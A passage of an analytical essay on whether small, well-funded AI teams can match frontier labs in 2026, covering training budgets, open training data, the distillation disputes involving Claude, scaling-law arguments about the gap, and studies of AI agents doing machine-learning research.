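Magic's $0.5 million model matched DeepSeek's as a base model but solved fewer than half as many problems. Nvidia's base model predicted worked math solutions better than DeepSeek's, but Nvidia's finished model came last, which Magic thinks may be due to weaker post-training. Both results suggest that a developer can match a rival's pretraining and still produce a much less useful model.

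The comparison puts Magic at a disadvantage, however, because the other companies had presumably used far more reinforcement learning. Magic's $4 million model beat DeepSeek's finished model with very little of it. The same model scored above 90% on AIME 2026, an easier competition, after reinforcement learning that used about 0.2% as much compute as its pretraining. That compute would cost around $8,000 at the pretraining run's price, although reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently. These results are good evidence that Magic's savings carry over to mathematical reasoning. They are weaker evidence for long tasks such as fixing a large program, and Magic lists learning from such tasks among the problems it still has to solve. Mirendil had only just begun post-training when it announced its model.

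Post-training for agents can take a lot of compute. Reflection spent four weeks pretraining Beam and another four post-training it. Ricursive Intelligence kept compute down for its model, Ripple, by carefully refining its recipe before the main run. It used 1.4 million practice attempts, about one-seventieth as many as Reflection. Ripple scored 80.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests whether an agent can complete tasks at a computer's command line, and Beam scored 80.1%.

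A team can also skip pretraining. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) describes how the coding company Cognition started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, and applied more. The model's score on Terminal-Bench rose from 72.7% to 81.5%, slightly above Ripple's. This supports Hugging Face's advice to try post-training an open model first.

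How well a model predicts text might better indicate how well it performs tasks if researchers chose the text more carefully. Most researchers choose designs by how well a model predicts web pages or similar material. *SWE-PreTrain* (Chai, 2026) measured how well small models predict the commands and edits that a coding agent writes, using 495 recorded sessions that the models hadn't seen. The models were trained from scratch only on other recordings of coding agents. One with 905 million parameters, not counting those that represent individual tokens, solved 34 of 91 real software problems from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Another with only 22.8 million solved three.

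This is mainly relevant to the second and third senses of frontier research, since such small models are far less capable than the best ones. It suggests that a small team could test ideas for agents directly, instead of assuming that a model that predicts web text better will also be a better agent. Larger models probably produced the recordings, so the approach still depends on someone having trained those models.

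### How close these models came to the best

No small team has matched the best models in 2026. Mirendil came second to Kimi K3 in its own comparison. Kimi K3 is one of the strongest open-weight models, but Willison reports that it lost to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on most of Moonshot's own benchmarks, and both of those models now have successors. Ripple claims to be the state of the art only among American open-weight models. In August, Ornith (2026) had reported 86.1% on Terminal-Bench for its own open model and 82.7% for a small version of DeepSeek V4.

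Small differences on that test mean little, because scores for the same model vary between sources. Pan and colleagues report 86.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 81.0% for GLM-5.2, while Ornith reports 85.0% and 82.7%. Ripple's lead of 0.4 points over Beam is smaller than either discrepancy, so it would be safer to call them equal. Matching Beam is still an achievement, since Beam has more than seven times as many parameters, and Ripple's smaller size makes it cheaper to run on a local machine.

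The largest runs by Magic, Arcee and Ricursive used between 1.3 and 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 100 to 380 times less than the estimate for Grok 4. Better methods can make up for some of that gap. If Magic's 48-fold reduction in compute on code held at the larger size, its $4 million model would predict code as well as a model trained with DeepSeek's recipe and almost 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is consistent with Magic's estimate that matching its model with DeepSeek's recipe would take more than $100 million. It is unclear whether the leading labs still use recipes as inefficient as DeepSeek's. If they have improved as much as Magic has, a gap of over 100× remains.

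### Who the small teams are

Most of these teams have few staff but a lot of funding. Magic had 23 people in 2024, according to Clover Infotech, an IT company. By then it had raised $465 million from investors including the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, as McKay reports in *Magic Secures $320M Funding, Partners with Google Cloud for AI Supercomputers*. Mirendil has about 20 staff and raised $200 million at a $1 billion valuation before releasing a model. Ricursive, whose founders Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini led research at Google on designing chips with machine learning, raised $300 million in January 2026.

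Mirendil's founders had also done this kind of work at large labs. According to *Mirendil* (Hamid, 2026), a post by one of the company's investors, Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta worked on training Google's Gemini before they moved to Anthropic. There Neyshabur co-led a team trying to build an AI scientist, and Mehta started the effort to automate AI research. An investor has reason to praise them, but their experience does seem unusually relevant to a project in which agents did most of the work. The "one researcher" also had about 20 colleagues from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind.

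凤凰网 concludes that Mirendil hasn't lowered the barrier much, since most people can't afford $10 million and few engineers could direct the agents as well as Mirendil did. That seems right for now. Mirendil thinks the bottleneck is now compute, data and the judgment of the person in charge, rather than the need for a team of specialists. Even if that's true, an individual without funding still lacks the compute and may not have had the chance to develop that judgment.

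Arcee is the best counterexample. VentureBeat reports that it raised a comparatively modest $24 million in 2024 and that Lucas Atkins, who led the Trinity project, had previously built voice agents for cars. But the $20 million Arcee spent is about 20,000 times the cost of Hugo Vergnes's $998 model.

### What each budget bought

At the lowest budgets, a few volunteers can train a model useful for learning and testing ideas. *Training a 2.7B MoE from scratch for $200* describes a group that rented one GPU at a time and passed the partly trained model from person to person. For tens of thousands of dollars, a team can run a large-scale search for better methods. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents did about 10,000 small runs in two weeks and cut the training steps needed in one version of the speedrun from 2,990 to 2,930.

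A start-up with as much money as Magic could in principle pay for a single run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which is more than most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models used. But if a $100 million final run accounted for 10% to 23% of a project's research compute, all of that compute would cost about $440 million to $1 billion. The table therefore lists the price of a run separately from that of a whole project.

| Budget | What it bought in 2026 | What the figure covers |
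|---|---|---|
| About $200 | A 2.7-billion-parameter model trained on 5.4 billion tokens | GPU rental |
| About $1,000 | Vergnes's 3.85-billion-parameter model | One training run |
| About $42,000 | Prime Intellect's 10,000 small runs, which beat the human record by 2% | 14,000 GPU-hours at $3 each |
| $60,000 to $107,000 | Nous Research's test of token superposition at 10 billion parameters | Two training runs |
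| $0.5 million | Magic's base model, about level with DeepSeek V4 Pro Base at predicting text | One training run |
| $4 million | Magic's larger base model, ahead of the open base models it tested | One training run |
| Under $10 million | Mirendil-Base, second to Kimi K3 at predicting new code | All compute for the project |
| $20 million | Arcee's Trinity models, the largest with 400 billion parameters | The six-month project |
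| $32 million | Ripple-65B, about level with the best American open-weight model at agentic coding | All research and development |
| $100 million | 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the price of Magic's larger run, or 1.5 × 10²⁶ at Vergnes's | One training run |

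## Training data as a constraint

A small team that can afford a training run also needs data, and some kinds are harder to get than others. Mirendil managed with free public data, but Arcee relied on another company to prepare 17 trillion tokens, almost half of them synthetic.

| Kind of data | Main use | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Public web text and code | Pretraining | Almost anyone |
| Licensed or private material, such as recent books and company code | Pretraining, specialized skills | Its owners, and anyone who can pay them |
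| Human demonstrations and reinforcement-learning environments | Post-training | Mostly large labs, though some are open |
| Records of real use | Post-training, finding weaknesses | Companies with many users |

### Marin's 25 trillion tokens

The supply of free training data is now large enough for most pretraining runs. Marin, an open project that trains language models, publishes its list of sources and its processing code. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how Marin turned 152 open datasets into the training mixture for its latest large run. The datasets contained 18.7 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens, about twice as many as Ricursive used for Ripple. Recent open-weight models have trained on 15 to 40 trillion tokens.

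Most of that text comes from the Allen Institute for AI, Nvidia, Hugging Face and an EU-funded language project. They built their datasets from public archives such as Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. Smaller groups contributed research papers, scanned books and math problems. Marin's catalogue also lists about a trillion tokens of English from Common Corpus, a collection by the French start-up Pleias. Small teams therefore depend on a few better-funded developers for free text, much as they do for free base models.

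Datasets made from the same archives overlap, so Marin's team first removed duplicates across the whole collection, a total of 2.13 trillion tokens. It then removed every document that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark. These documents held only 13.7 billion more tokens, but leaving them in could have made the model's test scores meaningless. With an earlier model, the team discovered late in training that an open data bundle contained material from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Exact matching still misses reworded or translated questions.

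About 23 trillion tokens remained. One program sorted the documents into 40 topics and another into five quality bands, which made 200 buckets. The team then had to decide how often to draw from each. Nobody can test 200 settings one at a time, so it trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures and fitted a formula of the form

predicted benchmark score = f(w₁, w₂, …, w₂₀₀)

where each w is the share of training text that comes from one bucket. The predictions guided the final mixture, in which the model may see a small, excellent bucket many times and a large, mediocre one only in part.

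A thousand runs of 10¹⁸ FLOP each would cost about $660 at Vergnes's price, and a thousand runs of 10¹⁹ about $6,600, so a small team could afford a search like this. The result may not hold at full scale, though, because a long run repeats its best documents many more times than a short one does, and repetition gradually stops helping.

Matthew Leavitt of DatologyAI, which prepared Arcee's data, thinks few small teams can do this work. He writes in *Automated Curation of Foundation-Scale Pretraining Datasets* that the best techniques "remain confined to large organizations with extensive in-house data teams." He has a commercial interest in that claim, and Marin is a good counterexample, at least for public text. According to *Training Marin 32B* (Google Open Source Blog, 2025), the project had one full-time research engineer by June 2025, with occasional help from PhD students. That engineer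 kept a 32-billion-parameter model training on about 6.4 trillion tokens, using Google's chips. The model beat the base version of Google's similar-sized Gemma 3 on 24 of 42 tests. Nobody outside the large labs can check whether the labs' private data is much better than Marin's.

### Books, experts and users

Private text can be very expensive. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. The settlement gives a sense of scale, though it isn't a market price. At that rate, $1 million buys about 330 books, or about 43 million tokens if a typical book has 130,000. Vergnes's $998 model trained on about 1,500 times as much text.

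Large labs also pay people to produce data for post-training. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren (2025) describes doctors and people with PhDs writing questions and worked answers. Labs also commission reinforcement-learning environments, each with a task, the tools for attempting it and a way of scoring the result. Some are working copies of websites such as Airbnb and Amazon for agents to practise on.

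Beren put the revenue of two major suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, at around $1 billion each, and thought most of it came from data for large labs. Epoch AI says OpenAI and Anthropic are each spending "in the billions" on data, including environments. These figures are rough, and current spending may be much higher. Beren thought it plausible that spending was growing three- to fourfold a year.

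Some environments are free. Prime Intellect runs a public hub where developers share them. SWE-Gym, an academic project from 2024, offers about 2,400 programming tasks from real Python projects, with tests that check the answers. Most environments in the open collections are for mathematics or code, because a program can easily check the answers. A small team will find far fewer for skills that need an expert judge or a realistic copy of a commercial product.

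Records of real use are harder still to replace. A company with millions of users can see what people ask for, where its model fails and how users correct it. Marin's catalogue includes large collections of coding-agent recordings, but those don't show what customers want. Some developers buy other companies' conversations, and *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that this practice is difficult to stop. The people in those conversations may not have agreed to the sale. A small team would do better to build a product that people use and ask them for permission to train on the records.

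### Distillation as a substitute

A strong model can write worked solutions far more cheaply than experts can, which makes distillation the obvious shortcut. Strictly, distillation trains the student on all of the teacher's probabilities, by minimizing

loss = −Σ q(t) × log p(t)

where q(t) and p(t) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to each possible next token t. If the teacher gives "sofa" 60% and "couch" 35%, the student learns that both are good choices. From text alone, it learns only that the teacher picked "sofa" this time. Outsiders usually get only the text from a closed model, and most people now call training on that distillation too.

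DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 as a teacher for several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models. Epoch AI gives the results:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME, competition math | MATH, easier competition math | GPQA Diamond, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
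| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

On the two tests other than MATH, the 7-billion-parameter student was more than 20 points behind R1, so a team that tested only on MATH might wrongly conclude that it had learned nearly everything. The smallest student scored 33.8% on GPQA, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

The training set was small, at about 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in total. One pass through it with the largest student takes about 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which would cost roughly $510 at Vergnes's price. Buying the text at R1's launch price of $2.19 per million tokens would have cost about $9,000. At $50 each, 800,000 solutions written by people would cost $40 million.

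Much of the benefit comes from the first few examples. The s1 team trained a closely related Qwen model on only 1,000 examples and reached 50.0% on AIME. DeepSeek's student model reached 72.6%, although the two teams also used different teacher models.

Epoch AI estimates that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap several-fold without closing it, but this estimate rests on patchy evidence. Compared with ordinary pretraining, DeepSeek's student models reduced the compute needed several-fold on GPQA and perhaps a hundredfold or more on MATH, so the saving depends heavily on the test. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens, but distillation was only part of its training. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tasks that need a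 lot of factual knowledge.

Distillation works better for building a specialized model than for matching the best models on all tasks, and it always needs a stronger model as the teacher. It can also make research on methods harder to interpret, because a better score might come from the teacher's answers instead of the team's idea.

Terms of service are another limit. Companies that sell access to closed models generally forbid customers to use the outputs to build a competitor. Some open-weight models don't have this restriction. For example, DeepSeek's license for R1 expressly permits distillation.

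### The dispute over Claude

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation legitimate in itself, but says these campaigns violated its terms of service and its ban on access from China. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to train its student models. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee in February, according to Just Security.

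It is less clear how much distillation helped. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert argues that it can help a great deal when a developer lacks its own training pipeline for a skill, but that most distillation is fairly benign and consists of using a model to clean and refine existing data.

Ofonagoro (2026), in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, reported that in June Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses from Claude. A Chinese industry researcher quoted by Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) put Alibaba's total for May to July at over 151 million exchanges. Anthropic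 also said that DeepSeek and Moonshot had secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers for training.

American companies disagreed about what to do. In July, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face signed a letter defending distillation as an essential technique and asking for narrow rules against unauthorized extraction. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) also quotes a Chinese compliance specialist who says neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation.

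The US government sided more with Anthropic. In September, a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) described distillation as the core of six Chinese companies' strategy. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributed much of China's apparent progress to distillation and recommended penalties. But as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out, the disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI overall. The number of exchanges indicates how hard a company tried but not how much its model improved. In its own experiments, which are more relevant, Anthropic found that distillation gave significant gains with fewer exchanges than these companies had collected.

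Technical safeguards have produced the clearest result so far. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic restricted access to Claude's reasoning and said this cut the amount that distillers extracted by 90% to 99%. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic also stopped users from altering parts of a conversation's history. It adds that by mid-October the US government had not put any of the companies on its trade blacklist over distillation. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) still described the practice as broadening in November.

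Restrictions aimed at distillation may also hurt small teams that have done nothing wrong. The s1 project depended on reading Gemini's reasoning, and a lab that hides reasoning from distillers hides it from academics too. Some research on model behavior also involves editing a conversation to see how the model continues. Small teams would lose more if the best open-weight models came out less often. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to at least twelve if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

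### Is progress mostly better data?

Beren argues that much of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. His best example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has almost the same design as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. He attributes the difference mainly to training on more text, and on text that more closely resembles the tasks developers use to test their models. He suggests checking this by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute, to see which change matters more.

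Dwarkesh's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment in which researchers took a public training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on the combinations. They compared how much compute each combination needed to reach the same average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and the newest recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

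Changing both together improved efficiency by 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years, rather than the 44× found by multiplying the separate gains. Data still mattered more, but the test favoured it. Most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, and on these the Pile, EleutherAI's varied collection, did worse than an older set of web pages linked from Reddit. A test of coding or legal knowledge might have ranked the two datasets differently.

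Scale is a bigger problem, because small models have little capacity to waste on bad text, whereas a large model may do better with a huge, messy dataset than with many passes through a small, clean one. Many model improvements are also meant to make large runs possible. FlashAttention and methods that prevent sudden jumps in loss, for example, would show little benefit at 10¹⁹ FLOP. The article acknowledges both points.

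Gundlach and colleagues' explanation, that a few methods become much more valuable with scale, is compatible with Beren's. They compared networks by how accurately each predicted text, which is a poor way to detect the benefit of training on more useful material. Epoch AI thinks both explanations are partly right. It favours data as the reason models had recently improved without much growth in training compute, but isn't sure this fits the evidence, because some studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very fast progress.

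Some of the compute that better data appears to save was used earlier by someone else. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute, but the 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher. A small team can benefit from such savings, but it still depends on large labs.

### What time can buy

If data matters this much, a team with time and little money can do useful work on methods. One run for each of the 49 combinations of recipe and dataset in Dwarkesh's smaller comparison would cost about $100 at Vergnes's price, so such a team can afford a fair first test of a new way of filtering text. The team should check the filter on several kinds of benchmark and at several sizes, since a filter can easily select for text that resembles one benchmark. Large labs can then try the method on their own data.

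For pretraining, starting from Marin's sources and code makes more sense than crawling the web again. A small team's time is better spent reading samples, finding errors and adding material on a subject it knows well.

The same kind of work is useful in post-training. Two people who each write ten tasks a day, with automatic checks, would have 1,000 in ten weeks, as many examples as s1 used. An open-weight model could supply the first worked solutions. If the model being trained sometimes succeeds at the tasks, reinforcement learning could then use its own attempts, and the team would no longer need a teacher model.

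This could produce an excellent model for one subject, or show something new about how models learn. It won't provide the range of training that a leading general-purpose model gets. A lab that spends $1 billion can buy a million tasks, even at $1,000 each.

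## Whether the gap is widening

The leading labs' spending on training has been growing several-fold a year, faster than most small teams' budgets. Whether that leaves small teams further behind depends on how much the extra money buys, and on who gains most from cheaper chips, better algorithms and AI agents that can do research.

### Diminishing returns to compute

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the big spenders' advantage will eventually shrink. They imagine two developers who each spend $1,000 on a training run in the same year. One spends $1,000 every year after that. The other's budget grows about 3.6-fold a year, roughly the historical rate for the largest models. Better hardware gives both of them 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year, and better algorithms make each unit of compute go 2.8 times as far. The loss follows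 a published scaling law:

L = 1.7 + 1,070 × C^−0.155

Here C is effective compute, meaning compute multiplied by the gains from algorithms. It grows 3.9-fold a year for the fixed budget and 14-fold for the growing one, so the second developer pulls ahead quickly. But its loss can't fall below 1.7, and as it nears that floor the first developer starts to catch up. Putting the paper's numbers into the formula gives this:

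| Years since the start | Growing budget | Gap in loss | How far the $1,000 model is behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.12 | 0.5 years |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.20 | 1.4 years |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.18 | 2.4 years |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 | 4.8 years |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.03 | 7.2 years |

On these numbers, the gap in loss peaks about 3.3 years after the time when the small budget was enough to train a leading model. Murray's *The rise of smaller ‘meek models’ could democratize AI systems*, an article from MIT's business school, puts the peak at roughly five years. A budget of $1,000 was enough in 2017, so on either figure the gap has been shrinking since the early 2020s.

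Measured in time, however, the gap keeps growing. The $1,000 model takes about two years to make the progress that the leading model makes in one, so it falls another six months behind each year. In year 10 its loss is only 0.09 higher, but the leading model had already reached the $1,000 model's loss almost five years earlier. So even if the calculation is correct, anyone who wants to match the best current models is worse off each year.

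### Does a small gap in loss mean a small gap in ability?

The argument depends on small differences in predicting text meaning small differences in what models can do. Gundlach and colleagues test this partly by asking how much text an ideal observer, who can see both models' predictions, must read to tell which is better with 95% confidence. Their formula works out as

tokens needed ≈ 2.65 / gap in loss

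which gives 13 tokens at the peak and 30 in year 10. A research brief on the paper, MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), concludes that users will find it increasingly difficult to tell the models apart. That may be true of casual users, who are much worse judges than an ideal observer. Still, 30 tokens is only a sentence or two, and a difference that shows up that quickly isn't obviously negligible.

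The paper also fits a curve that converts loss into MMLU scores, and the gap in scores widens and then narrows in much the same way. But the fitted curve levels off at 80%, and the gap on any test with a maximum score will narrow once the leader gets near the top.

Small differences in accuracy matter more on long tasks. If a model must get every step right, its chance of success is its accuracy on one step raised to the power of the number of steps. Over 100 steps, a model with 99% accuracy on each step succeeds in 37% of attempts, and one with 98% accuracy succeeds in 13%. When Gundlach and colleagues modeled tasks with several steps, the larger developer's advantage lasted longer. Frontier developers increasingly compete on tasks of this kind.

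They also say they are uncertain whether their conclusion applies to reinforcement learning. This is a more basic problem, because the scaling law describes how well a model predicts a fixed body of human text, and reinforcement learning can teach skills that the text doesn't contain. Large labs have since put a lot of compute into reinforcement learning, so the calculation describes a shrinking part of their work.

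The assumption that better algorithms help both developers equally is also doubtful. Gundlach's later comparison of LSTMs and transformers found that the biggest gains grow with scale. If algorithms make the $1,000 run only 1.8 times as efficient each year, while the larger developer's run still becomes 2.8 times as efficient, the gap in loss peaks at 0.31 instead of 0.20 and is still 0.19 in year 10.

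Data on training budgets are scarce. Training compute figures were unavailable for most models, so the analysis used parameter count as a rough substitute. By that measure, the gap between small models and the best ones appeared constant or growing. The analysis also implies that a $1,000 training run in 2026 should match the frontier of about 2021. CloverLM's developers spent several times that amount aiming to match GPT-3, which came out in 2020. This suggests that the true lag is longer than the calculated one, though a single project is weak evidence.

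They found much clearer convergence when they compared models by the price of using them. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens quickly approached the scores of the best models at any price.

### Cheap to run, expensive to train

Epoch AI found something similar for people who run models at home. A single top gaming GPU, which cost under $2,500, could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. In July 2025, for example, LG released a 32-billion-parameter model that scored 74% on the GPQA Diamond science test, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer. The data end in August 2025.

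Almost all of these models came from large companies, including Alibaba, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The few from small teams, such as s1 and Nous Research's DeepHermes 3, are fine-tuned versions of models that bigger developers pretrained. The lag of 6 to 12 months therefore measures how long hobbyists wait to use a capability after someone else has paid to create it. The lag would grow if those companies stopped releasing weights.

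Prices for using models have also fallen. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. By comparison, Gundlach and colleagues assume that a fixed training budget goes 3.9 times as far each year.

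A team studying how models behave can now buy a million answers from a model of a given ability for a small fraction of last year's price, and it can study many models on its own machine. But the important findings may concern the newest models, which are usually the most expensive or unreleased.

### Agents on the NanoGPT speedrun

AI agents could change the picture more than cheap models do, because they can replace some of the skilled staff that small teams lack. Mirendil's single researcher relied on them to train a large base model. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, describes what agents could do with no researcher at all. The company set 18 models to work on the version of the NanoGPT speedrun that counts training steps, in 153 separate runs. Each agent had eight H200 GPUs and no internet access. It started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps,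 when the human record stood at 2,600, and its score was

share of gap closed = (3,290 − agent's steps) / (3,290 − 2,600)

A new recipe counted only if its average loss over eight training runs was below the target by a margin that luck alone would produce about one time in a thousand. The table shows some of the results from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* (2026), with GPU costs calculated at $3 an hour.

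| Agent's model | Weights | Steps | Share of gap closed | Experiments | Days | GPU cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 2,726 | 81.7% | 811 | 8.7 | $5,000 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 2,920 | 53.6% | 292 | 2.9 | $1,700 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 2,930 | 52.2% | Not given | 3.6 | $2,100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 3,042 | 35.9% | 963 | 6.1 | $3,500 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 3,205 | 12.3% | 189 | 1.1 | $600 |

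A small team could afford any of these runs, even after paying for the agent's tokens. It could also have used an open-weight model, since Kimi K3 did about as well as Opus 5. The scores slightly overstate typical performance, because Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models and continued only the most promising. Two runs of the same model could differ by 54 steps after a day, or 8% of the whole gap.

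GPT-5.6 Sol ran the most experiments of any model but closed less than half as much of the gap as Fable 5. Prime Intellect found that nearly all the models came up with the same winning ideas, and that their results differed because of how they tested them. Weaker models dropped an idea after one unlucky run or a bug they had introduced themselves. Stronger models repeated borderline tests, removed changes that had stopped helping, and went back to rejected ideas when the rest of the recipe had changed. Fable 5 started testing pairs of changes that each made results worse alone but improved them together.

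None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. The winning changes all resembled published ones, and Prime Intellect couldn't tell whether the speedrun or the models caused the lack of novelty. It also cites a less favorable test by Intology, in which agents with eight H100s and about 2.7 days recovered less than 10% of the progress humans had made in five months.

### Agents against experts

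In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to separate judgment about experiments from coding ability. In each of eight AI research tasks, such as choosing pretraining data or fine-tuning models, the model under test decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while the same separate agent did the programming for everyone. Each attempt could use one H100 for up to 40 hours. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and compared the models with the best expert on each task.

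Their main measure is

compute multiplier = expert's GPU-hours / model's GPU-hours to reach the same score

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it typically needed less than half the computing time. Its average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including wages. A team with $10,000 could pay for one expert attempt or about 35 by Opus 5.5.

The multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final result, regardless of speed, had doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. Agents seem to be improving more in how fast they find good solutions than in how good those solutions are.

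The tasks also suited the agents because each had a clear score that took only minutes to calculate, which frontier research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of two older models fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. An automated reviewer classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a truly new component. None of the human experts' submissions had one either, so 40 GPU-hours may be too little compute to invent one.

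### Who gains more from agents

These results show that agents make a small team more productive, but not that it will catch up, because large labs have the same agents and more compute to run them on. Suppose, for illustration, that research output is proportional to √(labor × compute), and that a lab has 200 times a small team's staff and 10,000 times its compute.

| Case | Lab's advantage in labor | Lab's advantage in output |
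|---|---|---|
| No agents | 200× | 1,400× |
| Agents give both as much labor as they can use | 1× | 100× |
| Each runs agents in proportion to its compute | 10,000× | 10,000× |

In this made-up example, the same agents could shrink the lab's lead 14-fold or widen it sevenfold, depending on whether extra agents still help once a team has enough to keep its GPUs busy. Nobody knows the true formula. At $282 an attempt, a team with a few GPUs can already afford to keep them busy, but more thinking may still help. Jaffe and Sherburn found that making Claude Opus 5 think much longer between experiments raised its efficiency by 38% and its cost by 53%, although the uncertainty range included no gain.

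Large labs also use their best models before anyone else can. If the three-month doubling in *TasteVal* held for frontier research, a lab that used a model internally for three months before releasing it would get twice as much from each experiment as its customers did. The lab could keep that advantage indefinitely by delaying each release by the same amount.

The best outside evidence about a large lab comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and was confident that faster growth in training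 compute didn't explain it. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

The estimate is uncertain, because different ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier pace. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. This could mean that Anthropic was pulling ahead of other developers, but Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two other possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are.

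Outsiders can't easily tell whether the gap is widening, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company withheld confidential material that might speed up its competitors. If the material would help rivals as much as that suggests, secrecy is part of the gap, because small teams depend on published methods. They fall further behind both when a lab improves faster and when it publishes less.

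Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its own progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab credited the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organizational investment.

A month later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that AI's help in building the Gemini 4 models had been a major factor in their quality and rapid release (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (Radar Digital, 2026) adds that agents already control part of the compute used to develop future versions. These reports may be compatible with steady overall progress, because AI could be doing a growing share of the work and offsetting what would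 otherwise be a slowdown. An executive's interview is also weaker evidence than a measured trend.

Agents probably widen the gap for anyone trying to train the best model. For methods and discoveries, a small team's total output matters more than its share of the field's output, and agents clearly increase that total. But large labs may use agents to test the obvious, inexpensive ideas before small teams can. Small teams would then do better to work on questions that labs have little reason to ask, or where the hard part is noticing that something is odd.

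### Public and shared compute

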